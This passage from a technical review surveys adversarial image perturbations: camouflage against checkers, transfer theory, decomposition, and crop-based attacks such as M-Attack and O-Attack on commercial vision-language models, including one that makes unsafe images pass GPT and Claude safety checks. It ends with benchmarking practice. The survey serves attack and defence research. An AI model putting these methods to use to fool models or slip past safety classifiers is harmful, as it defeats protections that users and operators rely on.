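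Measurements by Zou and colleagues, averaged over 12 target models, fit this account. Without camouflage, the attack success rate (ASR) was 92.8%, and the models correctly labelled only 7.2% of images before processing. With 10 rounds of camouflage optimisation, the ASR fell slightly to 91.6%, and the share of images correctly labelled before processing rose to 37.2%. More rounds lowered the ASR further and improved the disguise.

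Zou and colleagues also made a version with no limit on the camouflage. In tests on commercial image classifiers from Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, it succeeded less often than the standard version. They suggest this was because processing didn't remove all of the extra camouflage. This is plausible, but they tested only 100 images for each attack and couldn't see how the services processed the images.

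On defended models, CAA's average ASR after processing was 96.3%, 13.5 points above the best earlier attack. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of camouflage, and the results without camouflage suggest that it lowers the ASR. CAA also uses a trained generator and larger images. Its ASR was measured after resizing and compression, while the other attacks were measured on images without this processing. Strong compression can cause some mistakes even on clean photographs. Testing all the attacks and the clean images after the same processing would show how much of the gain comes from CAA's perturbation.

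The camouflage worked better on adversarially trained models than on ordinary ones. Before processing, adversarially trained models labelled more than 84% of the images correctly on average, compared with only about 63% for ordinary models. A checker that isn't adversarially trained would therefore detect a wrong label in more than a third of cases. A checker that first resized and compressed the image exactly as the target does would also remove most of the camouflage, and so receive roughly the same image as the target.

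### The residual in generative edits

Images made with a diffusion model are especially hard to divide into an edit and a residual. The attacker changes a latent, and the decoder turns that single change into new colours, textures and faint pixel patterns. People might notice the new texture while the attacked model responds mainly to the faint pattern.

Some studies have filtered such images and measured attack success again. DiffAttack's images kept most of their effect after DiffPure cleaned them, and some of cAdv's recoloured images still fooled a classifier after JPEG compression. These tests measure how much of the whole change survives, but they don't isolate the residual's contribution, because a filter can weaken the visible edit and leave a coarse residual in place. No published study seems to have run the four-way test on generative edits, so the residual's share of their success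 is unknown.

The test could work for attacks like DiffAttack. A researcher could encode and decode a photograph without attacking it and use the result as the starting point. They could then compare the decoded images from before and after the attack and separate the visible differences from the faint ones, with people checking the result. Adding the faint differences to the original and to the visibly edited image would complete the four versions.

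### What people miss and a detector may find

Subtracting a denoised copy of an image from the image itself can expose a residual even when the unedited original is unavailable. In *Detecting Patch Adversarial Attacks with Image Residuals*, Arvinte, Tewfik and Vishwanath (2020) used this method to detect patches. They denoised each image with a wavelet method and passed the difference to a network trained to distinguish clean images from adversarial ones.

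In the earlier two-pixel example, a filter that smooths 134 and 126 to 130 leaves a difference of (+4, −4), which is the residual. The detector can compute this without the original pixel values of 100. But a residual of (+4, +4) would leave no difference. Filtering a real photograph also leaves behind its own grain and edges, so the network has to learn which patterns are unusual. Success at detecting patches shows that the difference from a cleaned copy can carry a recognisable trace of an attack, but because patches are often visible, it doesn't prove that the method finds changes people miss.

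Zou and colleagues tested images from CAA and from earlier attacks on a detector of adversarial images. CAA's images passed 89.2% of the time, about four times the rate for the other attacks, so the detector caught most of the images from those attacks, which had the same pixel budget. The detector relies on how a model responds to an image, and that response can change a great deal even when the pixels barely do. CAA's images usually passed because their camouflage keeps the model's response close to normal until after the check.

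Zhang and colleagues note that an algorithm might still find statistical evidence of the smooth perturbation in their examples, even though people couldn't see it after magnification. An attacker who knows the detector can try to evade it by adding the detector's output to the loss, but this restricts the perturbation further and may lower its success against the target.

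## What makes a perturbation work on other models

The usual explanation of transfer is that networks trained on similar images rely on some of the same patterns, and that a perturbation works on other models to the extent that it contains those patterns.

The four-value linear model from earlier shows how this could work. The source model's weights are (3, −1, 0.5, 0.5). Suppose the target's weights are (1, −1, −2, 0.5). A perturbation that matches the signs of the source's weights, (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1), raises the source's score by 0.50 but the target's by only 0.05, mainly because the third weights have opposite signs. Leaving the third value unchanged reduces the source's increase by a tenth, to 0.45, but makes the target's increase five times as large, at 0.25. A real attacker can't see the target's weights, so they need another way to tell which parts of a perturbation only work on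 the source.

### Predictive patterns that people don't notice

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave the best-known version of this explanation. They call any function $f$ that turns an image into a number a feature. With two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if it still does so after the worst change the budget allows:

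$$\mathbb{E}\left[y f(x)\right] \ge \rho, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} y f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma$$

where $\rho$ and $\gamma$ are positive. Suppose a feature that measures ear shape has an average agreement of 0.8, and the attacker can lower it by at most 0.2. The feature remains useful under attack, at 0.6. A feature that measures a faint texture might average 0.4. If the attacker can lower it by 1, it falls to −0.6 and points to the wrong class. Ordinary training uses both features, because it rewards anything that predicts the label. Two networks trained on similar data will probably learn many of the same fragile features, so a perturbation that flips them in one network should flip them in the other.

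Ilyas and colleagues tested whether adversarial perturbations really contain predictive patterns:

1. They took each training image in CIFAR-10 and picked a new label at random, such as "cat" for a photograph of a truck.
2. They added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network label the truck as a cat.
3. They stored the perturbed truck under the label "cat".
4. They trained a new network from scratch on the relabelled images.

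To a person, the labels in this training set look random. Yet the new network classified unaltered test photographs with good accuracy, so it must have learned something from the perturbations that is true of real cats. In a related experiment, Ilyas and colleagues got the same results when the new network had a different architecture, which suggests that the images don't merely encode the first network's weights.

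One objection is that some adversarial images contain no such patterns. Nakkiran constructed examples from which a new network can't learn anything that generalises, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial vulnerability can also have other causes. If Ilyas and colleagues' explanation of transfer is right, examples like Nakkiran's should transfer poorly.

Goh pointed out that the definitions allow a useful but fragile feature to be the sum of a robust feature, such as ear shape, and a useless one that the attacker can easily change. The attack would then exploit only the useless part. Ilyas and colleagues replied that their experiment rules this out, because a network that had learned the useless part would do badly on real photographs.

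*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) accepts that networks share fragile features but argues that these rely on the same underlying patterns as more robust features, rather than being separate from them. It also argues that the fragile features may be easier for people to interpret than the perturbations suggest. If this is right, an attacker could improve transfer by making the perturbation resemble recognisable content of the wrong class, which is roughly what the best attacks on vision-language models do.

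The relabelling experiment shows that perturbations contain patterns that other networks can learn. It doesn't measure how much of a perturbation consists of those patterns, or how much of its transfer success depends on them.

### Splitting a perturbation into parts

In *Adversarial Example Decomposition*, He, Lou and colleagues (2018) proposed that a perturbation has three parts and tried to separate them. One part depends on the training data, one on the network's architecture, and one on the random weights the network started from. They call the last part noise-dependent, where "noise" refers to the random starting weights, not to how the image looks.

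They trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random start. Attacking the first network gave an ordinary perturbation $\delta$. Attacking the average of the other nine gave a noise-reduced perturbation $\delta_{nr}$, since the quirks of nine networks should largely cancel out. The noise-dependent part is what remains of $\delta$ after removing its component in the direction of $\delta_{nr}$:

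$$\delta_{noise} = \delta - \frac{\delta \cdot \delta_{nr}}{\|\delta_{nr}\|_2^2}\, \delta_{nr}$$

The perturbation budget was about 4 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. The table gives the percentage of images whose predicted label changed on the first network and on five other ResNet-18 copies that were not used in the attack.

| Perturbation | First network | New copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.3 | 46.7 |
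| Noise-reduced | 63.7 | 59.5 |
| Noise-dependent part | 60.2 | 20.3 |

The noise-dependent part works nearly as well as the whole perturbation on the first network but less than half as well on the copies. The proportions that He and colleagues report imply that this part has about 96% of the original's $\ell_2$ length, so size can't explain the drop. Most of an ordinary perturbation therefore seems to be specific to one trained network, and a small remainder makes a large difference to transfer.

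He and colleagues then mixed the two parts in different proportions and set every entry to the maximum allowed magnitude, so all the mixtures had the same $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ size and differed only in their signs. The original perturbation, after the same treatment, fooled the first network on 69.8% of images and the new copies on 51.0%. A mixture of 1.5 parts noise-reduced to 1 part noise-dependent fooled them on 69.4% and 62.8%. Changing only the signs therefore raised transfer by almost 12 points and lowered success on the first network by just 0.4 points, although finding the better pattern took nine extra networks.

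To separate the architecture-dependent part of a perturbation from the data-dependent part, He and colleagues repeated the procedure with four architectures. They started from the noise-reduced perturbation for one architecture and continued the attack on networks of the other three, which gave the data-dependent part. They then subtracted the direction of this part from the noise-reduced perturbation, which left the architecture-dependent part. The table shows their results averaged over the four choices of starting architecture, again in percent and on networks that the attack had not used.

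| Perturbation | Same architecture | Other architectures |
|---|---|---|
| Noise-reduced | 60.3 | 47.2 |
| Data-dependent part | 56.6 | 59.7 |
| Architecture-dependent part | 40.9 | 28.1 |

The pattern fits the proposal, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The data-dependent part works about equally well on all the architectures partly because the attack used all of them to make it. The architecture-dependent part scored 52.9% on the networks used to make it and only 40.9% on new networks of the same type, so a good deal of it is still specific to individual networks. The networks were also trained for only 10 passes through the data.

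### One perturbation for many images

The decomposition averages over networks, but an attacker can also average over images to look for one perturbation that works on all of them. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced these universal perturbations in 2016. Later methods used a neural network trained to produce a perturbation for each new image in a single pass.

A universal perturbation has to work on many images. Like a mask, this constraint can't improve the best possible white-box attack on any one image. The advantage of a universal perturbation is that the attacker can reuse it. Universality may or may not help transfer to other models, since a universal perturbation can't exploit the details of one image but may still exploit the quirks of the source model.

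*Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) explains why targeted universal attacks on commercial VLMs are hard. Attacks on single images often match small regions of the image to regions of a second image. A universal perturbation is shared across many images, so it can't rely on what any one of them has in those regions. When the attacker has only a few example images, the result also depends heavily on the starting point. The paper's attack learns a good starting point from many different targets. On unseen images, its success rate was 23.7% higher on GPT-4o and 19.9% higher on Gemini 2.0 than that of the best earlier universal attack.

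Warnecke and Rieck (2026), in *Almost for Free*, propose something between a universal perturbation and one made for a single image. They share a rule instead of a pattern. The rule is a small convolutional filter, a grid of weights $k$ that slides over the image and replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of its neighbourhood. The adversarial image is the original plus the filtered copy:

$$x_{adv} = x + x * k$$

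An attacker with white-box access to a source model chooses the filter weights that most increase the model's loss over a set of training images, with a penalty on large weights. A filter of 3 by 3 pixels has just 27 weights over three colour channels. Once the weights are chosen, perturbing a new image takes one pass of the filter and no gradients.

The perturbation is weak in smooth areas and strong along edges and in fine texture. For example, in one filter trained on a ResNet-50, the nine weights for a colour channel add up to about 0.1 when scaled so that the largest has a magnitude of 1. A flat area where every pixel is 100 then gives an output of about 10, while a checkerboard of single pixels that differ from their average by 10 gives an output with a magnitude of about 63. Warnecke and Rieck started from the observation that maps of what a network attends to look a lot like the output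 of an edge detector.

The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures image quality, and a higher PSNR means the image is closer to the original. A PSNR of 30 corresponds to a typical change of about 8 steps per pixel value, and a PSNR of 20 to about 25 steps. The table shows each filter's success on each model it was not trained on, as a percentage of the success of a filter trained on that model.

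| Filter trained on | Tested on | PSNR 20 | PSNR 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | ResNet-50 | 102 | 98 |
| VGG-13 | Inception v3 | 96 | 102 |
| ResNet-50 | VGG-13 | 93 | 50 |
| ResNet-50 | Inception v3 | 82 | 51 |
| Inception v3 | VGG-13 | 86 | 91 |
| Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | 69 | 75 |

Warnecke and Rieck argue that a filter with so few weights can't adapt much to the quirks of one model. The VGG-13 filter supports this, since it works about as well on the other models as their own filters do. But the ResNet-50 filter loses half its relative success at the higher image quality. A larger filter trained on the ResNet-50 may help explain this loss. At a PSNR of 30, 39% of its successes ended in the label "window screen", so it may produce a mesh-like texture to which the ResNet-50 is unusually sensitive.

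The percentages are relative, so even a weak attack can have a high one. Warnecke and Rieck give two different ranges for the success of 3 by 3 filters, 30% to 80% in one place and 45% to 94% in another. They did not compare how well the filters and a gradient attack transfer at the same PSNR, so it is unclear whether a rule shared across images transfers better than a perturbation made for one image.

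### How the search shapes the pattern

Attackers with only one source model can change the search for a perturbation by varying the conditions under which they compute the gradient, although they can't average out that model's quirks by using other networks.

Momentum averages the gradient over past steps, while random input transformations average it over altered copies of the image. DIM, one such method, randomly resizes and pads the image before computing the gradient. A perturbation that depends on exact pixel positions stops working on these copies, so the search moves towards patterns that still work when shifted or resized. TIM has a similar effect because it smooths the gradient over blocks of 7 by 7 pixels, which also makes the perturbation coarser.

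Other methods search for regions where the loss is both high and flat, meaning that it changes slowly as the image changes. The idea is that another model's loss is slightly shifted relative to the source model's. After such a shift, the loss would be low for a perturbation that was at a narrow peak, but still high for one in a wide flat region.

The Residual Perturbation Attack (ResPA), which Peng, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Residual Perturbation Attack*, proposed, belongs to this family. (They are a different group from the one behind the structure-preserving attack.) Earlier methods test for flatness by moving a short way against the current gradient, to a nearby point where the loss should be lower, and then raising the loss there too. Peng and colleagues argue that this probe tends to land in the steepest spot nearby, and that raising the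 loss in that one spot does little to flatten the surroundings. ResPA chooses the probe differently. In each of its 10 steps, it does the following:

1. Compute the gradient $\nabla$ at the current image and blend it with a running average $e$ of earlier gradients: $M = \theta e + (1-\theta)\nabla$, with $\theta = 0.6$.
2. Subtract the blend from the current gradient to get the residual gradient, $g_{res} = \nabla - M$.
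3. Pick five random points $x_i$ around the current image, with each pixel value up to 24 steps away.
4. From each point, move a fixed distance $\rho$ against the residual gradient to a probe point, $x_i^* = x_i - \rho\, g_{res} / \|g_{res}\|$.
5. Compute the gradient of the loss at both points and combine them, with a weight of 0.4 on $x_i$ and 0.6 on $x_i^*$.
6. Average the five results, use the average to update $e$ and the momentum total, and move each pixel value by 1.6 steps, within a limit of 16.

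Substituting the first formula into the second gives

$$g_{res} = \theta\,(\nabla - e)$$

so the residual gradient is simply the difference between the current gradient and the running average, scaled by $\theta$. Suppose the gradient has been (3, 0) for some time and is now (3, 1). Older methods would probe mainly along the first value. ResPA's residual gradient is (0, 0.6), so it probes only along the second, where the loss has just begun to behave differently. In the first step there is no history, $e$ is zero, and ResPA probes in the same direction as the older methods.

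Peng and colleagues tested untargeted attacks on eight ImageNet classifiers with a budget of 16/255. With Inception v3 as the source, ResPA's success rate on the other seven models averaged 59.5%, compared with 58.4% for PGN, an earlier flatness method, and 37.1% for momentum alone. The averages rise to 64.6%, 63.6% and 45.0% when they include Inception v3 itself, on which all three attacks succeed every time.

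Most of the gain over momentum therefore comes from features that ResPA shares with PGN, and the new probe direction adds about a percentage point. On two other source models, ResPA led PGN by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points. The lead over momentum also reflects extra computation, because ResPA computes at least ten gradients per step and momentum computes one. Peng and colleagues found that sampling more than five points improved transfer further.

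The source model matters as much as these refinements. Six of the classifiers were attacked with images made on Inception v3 and with images made on a ResNet-50. On those six, the average success rate was 58.9% for plain momentum on the ResNet-50 and 56.8% for ResPA on Inception v3.

The gains from different kinds of averaging partly add up. With the ResNet-50 as source, the average success rate across eight models was 79.6% for DIM, 84.6% for ResPA and 91.0% for both together. Using several source models also raises success rates. On a vision transformer, the momentum attack's success rate rose from 49.5% with the ResNet-50 alone to 72.3% with three convolutional source networks, and ResPA's rose from 75.5% to 94.0%. None of the sources was a transformer, so the gain is consistent with the idea that patterns that work on several models are likely to work on another.

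### Direction and size inside the network

All the methods so far raise the loss at the network's output. Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, target an intermediate layer instead. They argue that the direction of an existing perturbation is a useful guide but not the best direction for transfer, so the attacker should be willing to deviate from it to produce a larger change in that layer. This trade-off is impossible in the image itself because the budget fixes the perturbation's size, but perturbations with the same budget can produce changes of different sizes inside the network.

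Their method starts from a finished adversarial image $x'$ and looks for a better one, $x''$. If $F_l(x)$ is the output of layer $l$, the two images change that output by

$$\Delta' = F_l(x') - F_l(x), \qquad \Delta'' = F_l(x'') - F_l(x)$$

and the attack maximises the dot product $\Delta'' \cdot \Delta'$ within the original pixel budget. The dot product grows with the size of the new change and shrinks as its direction turns away from the old one. Suppose the first image changes the layer by a length of 10. A new change of length 16 that is 45 degrees off course still reaches 11.3 along the original direction, so the attack prefers it. At 60 degrees off course it reaches only 8, and the attack would do better to stay with the original.

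On CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues compared 20 steps of MIM with 10 steps of MIM followed by 10 steps of their own attack. With a ResNet-18 as source, switching to their attack lowered the average accuracy of three other networks from 38.0% to 32.9%, but raised the ResNet-18's own accuracy from 5.7% to 11.3%. As in the four-value model, the attack was weaker in the white-box setting but transferred better.

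Starting from C&W gave a much larger gain, lowering accuracy on the other networks from 86.8% to 46.9%. C&W's small perturbations leave much of the allowed budget unused, so a good part of that gain probably comes from changing the pixels more.

The best layer was usually in the middle of the network. Huang and colleagues could choose it using only the source model. They measured how much each version of the attack disturbed each layer, then took the last layer at which the disturbance peaked. A version that set the balance between direction and size with a separate weight did slightly better, but the best weight differed from model to model.

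Later researchers kept the idea but disputed the details. *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack* (2020) notes that attacks generally transfer better when they cause larger disturbances in the middle layers. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) argue that two-stage methods inevitably drift from the guiding direction, which can weaken the attack. They look for a good direction and a large size at the same time.

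### Closed vision-language models

Commercial VLMs are a hard test of transfer because the attacker doesn't know their weights, architecture or training data. Early targeted attacks mostly failed on them. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao et al., 2025) examined the failures and found that the perturbation values were spread almost uniformly over the allowed range, with no clear structure. The models often detected that something was wrong with the image without recognizing the intended content. In 45% to 76% of failed attacks on Gemini 2.0, depending on the method, the model's description was vague, with words like "blurry" or "abstract".

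Their method, M-Attack, uses three versions of CLIP as source models. In each of 300 steps it cuts a random crop covering 50% to 100% of the image, enlarges it to full size and moves it closer to a second image, $x_{tgt}$, in the source models' outputs:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3} \cos\left(f_j(\text{crop}(x+\delta)),\; f_j(\text{crop}(x_{tgt}))\right)$$

An attack that compares only whole images can reach a high similarity with a faint signal spread over the entire picture. With random crops, each part of the image has to resemble the second image when enlarged on its own, so the attack has to put recognisable detail into many regions. Because the crops overlap, details from different steps build up, especially in the centre, which nearly every crop includes. Source models that divide the image into small patches contribute fine detail, and those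 with larger patches contribute overall structure.

The ablations support this account. Matching whole images produced the highest similarity on the source models and the lowest success on the closed ones. Cropping the perturbed image was essential, but cropping the second image made little difference. Random rotations and shifts, which also move parts of the image out of view, worked fairly well, but random colour changes did not. Using one source model instead of three cut success by about 40%. M-Attack's perturbations were also slightly smaller than those of the earlier attacks, so larger changes to the image don't explain their success.

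The table gives Li and colleagues' results from March 2025, in percent, on 100 images with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The ASR counts an attack as successful if the caption rating is above 0.3, and the last column counts it only if every keyword matches.

| Model | ASR | All keywords matched |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | 13 |
| GPT-4.5 | 95 | 15 |
| o1 | 94 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78 | 11 |
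| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 81 | 17 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29 | 3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37 | 3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 35 | 6 |

The models that reason before answering were about as vulnerable as the others. Li and colleagues suggest this is because these models reason in text, after the same vision components have misread the image.

M-Attack's successors from 2025 and 2026 mostly keep the crops and target more of the patterns that models share. FOA-Attack (2025) also matches local parts of the two images, and M-Attack-V2 uses several crops in each step. MPCAttack, from *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026), adds two source models trained differently from CLIP. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep M-Attack's three source models but use more of their internal representations. They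 compared the representations inside CLIP models and open VLMs and found that some late layers resembled the target's layers more closely than the final layer did.

O-Attack therefore averages the similarity to the second image over a range of late layers. It also uses dropout, which switches off random parts of the source models during the attack, and slightly more of them as the attack goes on. It penalises perturbations that work much better on some source models or crops than on others. Dropout and the penalty both discourage the attack from relying on the quirks of one model. Without dropout, average success on six commercial models fell from 81.4% to 71.2%. Without text descriptions of the two images, which O-Attack uses and M-Attack doesn't, success fell to 64.2%, so part of O-Attack's lead over M-Attack comes from extra information.

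The next table shows success rates in percent from September 2026, for 1,000 images with the same budget of 16/255 but a stricter similarity threshold of 0.5.

| Model | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | O-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1 | 35.0 | 46.5 | 43.5 | 77.2 |
| Claude 4.6 | 42.8 | 50.2 | 76.4 | 76.7 | 81.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 38.2 | 48.3 | 66.7 | 77.6 | 80.9 |
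| Grok 4.3 | 37.6 | 50.1 | 79.6 | 66.3 | 85.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 40.9 | 41.4 | 77.9 | 77.7 | 83.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 49.5 | 52.2 | 67.8 | 76.2 | 79.7 |

In 2025, M-Attack succeeded three times as often on GPT-4o as on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the 2026 models the order is reversed, so the resistance of a developer's earlier models is weak evidence of how well its next one will resist. Success rates also differ less between most of these models under the newer attacks.

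Perturbation size doesn't explain O-Attack's lead over M-Attack. With a budget of 12/255, O-Attack's perturbations were about 13% shorter than M-Attack's at 16/255, yet they succeeded on an average of 67.3% of images across these six models, compared with 39.7% for M-Attack. The per-model results at the smaller budget are all whole percentages, which suggests a sample of about 100 images, but a 28-point gap is too large to be due to chance.

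The success threshold affects the measured success rate even more than the choice of attack does. M-Attack had scored 95% on GPT-4o at a threshold of 0.3, but when *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) retested it, the rate was 22.4% at 0.8 and 6.4% at 0.9. The paper's own attack, PRAF-Attack, reached 17.7% on GPT-5.4, 25.5% on Gemini 3.1 and 30.7% on Claude 4.7 at 0.8. At 0.9, the attack from *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* scored 3.8% on GPT-5.4 and 12.1% on Claude Opus 4.6. The perturbations usually make the model describe the main subject of the second image, but rarely in enough detail for the two captions to match closely.

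An attacker sometimes needs much less than that. Nie and colleagues used O-Attack on unsafe images and asked two newer models whether each image was safe. GPT-5.5's detection rate fell from 76.3% to 9.1%, and Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. More reasoning didn't reliably help. In a separate captioning test, GPT-5.5 adopted the false content in 64% of cases without reasoning and 70% with high reasoning effort.

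## Comparing designs on equal terms

A difference in success rate is evidence about the design of a perturbation only if everything else is the same across the compared attacks, including the images, the source and target models, the amount of computation and the size of the change. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reviewed earlier work and judged only about half of the published comparisons of transfer to be fair.

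The choice of images matters because some are much easier to attack than others. For example, a hypothetical attack that fools a model on 90% of easy images and 30% of hard ones would have a success rate of 60% if half the test images were easy, and 72% if 70% were. The success rates of two equally good attacks could therefore differ by 12 percentage points if their developers tested them on different images.

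Chance also affects measured success rates. For a success rate near 60%, a random sample of 100 images gives a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and a sample of 1,000 gives about 3. Running both attacks on the same images helps because researchers can count the images on which only one attack succeeds. They need this count to judge a lead as small as ResPA's one point over an earlier method.

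### Success at a given level of visibility

Suppose attack A succeeds on 60% of images at an SSIM of 0.95, and attack B on 75% at 0.85. B fools the model more often, but A changes the picture less, so neither is better on both counts. Raising A's perturbation budget until its SSIM also falls to 0.85 might increase its success rate to 80%, above B's, or only to 70%.

Running each attack at several budgets gives a curve of success against visibility. If two curves cross, one design is better for faint changes and the other for obvious ones, which a single score for each attack would hide. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Petrov and Hospedales, 2019) went partway toward this comparison by limiting the largest pixel change and also using SSIM in its final evaluation.

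When several attacks succeed almost every time, it is more informative to fix the success rate and compare visibility. The attacker then solves

$$\min_\delta\; D(x,\, x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad m(x+\delta) \le -c$$

Here $D$ measures visible change, $m$ is the correct label's lead over the strongest wrong label, and $c$ is the margin by which the wrong label has to win. A primal-dual method solves such problems by adjusting the perturbation and a weight $\lambda$ in turn:

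$$\delta \leftarrow \delta - \alpha\, \nabla_\delta (D + \lambda m), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \beta\,(m + c)\right)$$

While the attack fails, $m + c$ is positive and $\lambda$ grows, so the updates mostly help fool the model. Once the wrong label leads by more than $c$, $\lambda$ shrinks and the updates mostly make the perturbation less visible. The perturbation can therefore become fainter while still fooling the source model. Transfer is less certain, because a perturbation that only just fools the source model may be too weak to fool another. C&W, which is also designed to produce small perturbations, transferred poorly in Bhattad and colleagues' tests.

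### The same budget, different visible changes

*Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the 2023 paper, measured how visible 23 attacks were under the same $\ell_\infty$ budget of 16/255. The table covers six of them. DIM randomly resizes and pads the image. IAA modifies the source network and tunes the modifications for transfer. RFA uses an adversarially trained source, and CDA trains a generative network to produce perturbations. The second column converts the reported PSNR to a typical (root-mean-square) change per pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255. The last column is the untargeted transfer rate to a DenseNet-121.

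| Attack | Typical change (steps) | SSIM | LPIPS | Transfer ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 10.0 | 0.714 | 0.175 | 79.6 |
| DIM | 10.2 | 0.713 | 0.176 | 99.0 |
| MIM | 14.6 | 0.576 | 0.290 | 85.7 |
| IAA | 12.1 | 0.671 | 0.205 | 99.5 |
| RFA | 15.1 | 0.751 | 0.226 | 77.7 |
| CDA | 15.7 | 0.605 | 0.337 | 99.2 |

Under the same limit, MIM's perturbations have about 45% greater $\ell_2$ length than PGD's. This fits Dong and colleagues' suggestion that momentum helps transfer partly by increasing that length. MIM's 6-point lead over PGD is therefore weak evidence that its perturbations have a better pattern.

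DIM provides much stronger evidence. Its perturbations match PGD's on all three measures of change, but their transfer success rate is 19 percentage points higher. DIM did use more computation, because it averaged the gradient over five altered copies of the image at each of 50 steps. But Zhao and colleagues chose the number of steps so that the attacks would converge, so running PGD for more steps would probably not have closed the gap.

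Zhao and colleagues conclude that all existing transfer attacks sacrifice invisibility. That is fair for MIM and CDA, but DIM's sacrifice is negligible on these measures. As with the norms, the choice of measure can reverse the ranking, so one score isn't enough. RFA makes one of the largest typical changes of all 23 attacks but has the best SSIM, because its perturbations follow the shapes in the picture and leave the structure that SSIM measures largely intact.

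The pattern of a perturbation can also reveal which attack produced it. Zhao and colleagues trained a network to identify the attack behind an image, using 400 perturbed images from each attack, and then tested it on others. It correctly identified all 100 of CDA's test images but only 34 of DIM's, mostly because it confused DIM with similar attacks. CDA also made the target model label almost every image as a harp. An investigator who saw many of these mistakes could guess which attack caused them, even if each image looked normal.

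### Equal computation

Comparisons often let a newer attack use more gradients per step than the older one. VT, which is newer than DIM, averages gradients at random points near the image. Zhao and colleagues made adversarial images on Inception v3 and tested them on a ResNet-50. VT with 20 copies of the image succeeded 68.6% of the time, compared with 65.4% for DIM with one copy. DIM reached 76.5% when it also used 20 copies, so VT's apparent lead came from extra computation. In their tests, DIM beat all four later attacks of this type when each used the same number of copies.

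To explain DIM's lead, Zhao and colleagues measured how much each attack's alterations changed the model's score for its top label. The change was largest for DIM, at 0.23, and lowest for Admix, at −0.035, which blends in images of other classes and transferred worst. But VT's change was closest to zero, at 0.00009, yet VT transferred to Inception v3 better than every attack except DIM. Varied copies may help, but this measure doesn't fully explain which attacks transfer.

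Giving every attack the same number of steps isn't necessarily fair either. Momentum attacks peaked within 10 steps in these tests and could then get worse, while other kinds needed many more steps, so short runs favour momentum attacks and long runs penalise them. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend plotting the transfer rate against the number of steps.

### What the 2026 benchmark ranks

Wang and colleagues sorted more than a hundred transfer attacks into six categories and tested most of them under common settings. They used 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs and a perturbation budget of 16/255, with 10 steps of 1.6/255 for untargeted attacks. The source model was a ResNet-50 unless a method required another, and the targets were four convolutional networks, four vision transformers and five defences.

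The table gives the success rate, in percent, of the best untargeted attack in each category. The published averages include white-box results on the ResNet-50. For the ensemble attack, they include white-box results on all four convolutional networks, because the attack uses all four as sources. The last column gives averages for the transformers and defences alone.

| What the attack changes | Best attack | Published average | Nine other models |
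|---|---|---|---|
| The images used to compute the gradient | OPS | 91.2 | 88 |
| The source model | DRA | 86.4 | 82 |
| How it calculates and accumulates gradients | MEF | 77.5 | 70 |
| Trains a network to produce perturbations | LTP | 75.1 | 64 |
| The number of source models | MBA | 74.1 | 63 |
| The loss | BFA | 71.6 | 62 |

The order is the same in both columns. For comparison, plain MIM's average falls from 38.3% to 28%. Using a basic ensemble to attack the four convolutional networks together raises the 28% to 52%, though MEF does better with one source.

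All these attacks have the same $\ell_\infty$ limit, so the benchmark mainly ranks methods of searching for perturbations. We can learn about design from it only through the patterns each method tends to find, and it doesn't report how visible those patterns are. Its common settings also fix the number of steps but not the number of gradients computed. OPS combines gradients from many transformed images, so some of its lead may come from using more computation.

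Wang and colleagues advise against ranking attacks across categories, because an attacker can combine them. They also found several practices that bias comparisons:

- **Outdated baselines.** AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, which came after VMI-FGSM (VT with momentum), averaged 36.3% and 39.9%, compared with 52.7% for VMI-FGSM.
- **Baselines from another category.** Some papers compare an attack that transforms images only with attacks that change the gradient calculation, which tend to be weaker.
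- **Different model weights.** Newer versions of standard ResNets had stronger data augmentation in training and are more robust, so two papers that both attack a "ResNet-50" may face targets of different difficulty.
- **Unsaved images.** Some studies test perturbations with fractional pixel steps, which saving the image would round off. The error matters most at budgets of one or two steps.
- **Unreported computation.** Many recent attacks gain from averaging gradients over several copies, and Wang and colleagues ask researchers to report the cost.

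The benchmark results are consistent with what Zhao and colleagues found about using multiple copies. DEM, which extends DIM to several resized copies, has an average success rate of 68.1%, compared with 49.6% for DIM and 56.6% for Admix.

In Wang and colleagues' tests of targeted attacks, L2T, which learns a combination of image transformations, had an average success rate of 56.6%, compared with 41.3% for Everywhere Attack, which optimises many regions of the image at once. They nevertheless name Everywhere Attack as the best targeted method that transforms images. L2T was originally an untargeted attack, so a method designed for the harder, targeted task isn't always the best at it.

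### How filters and defences change the order

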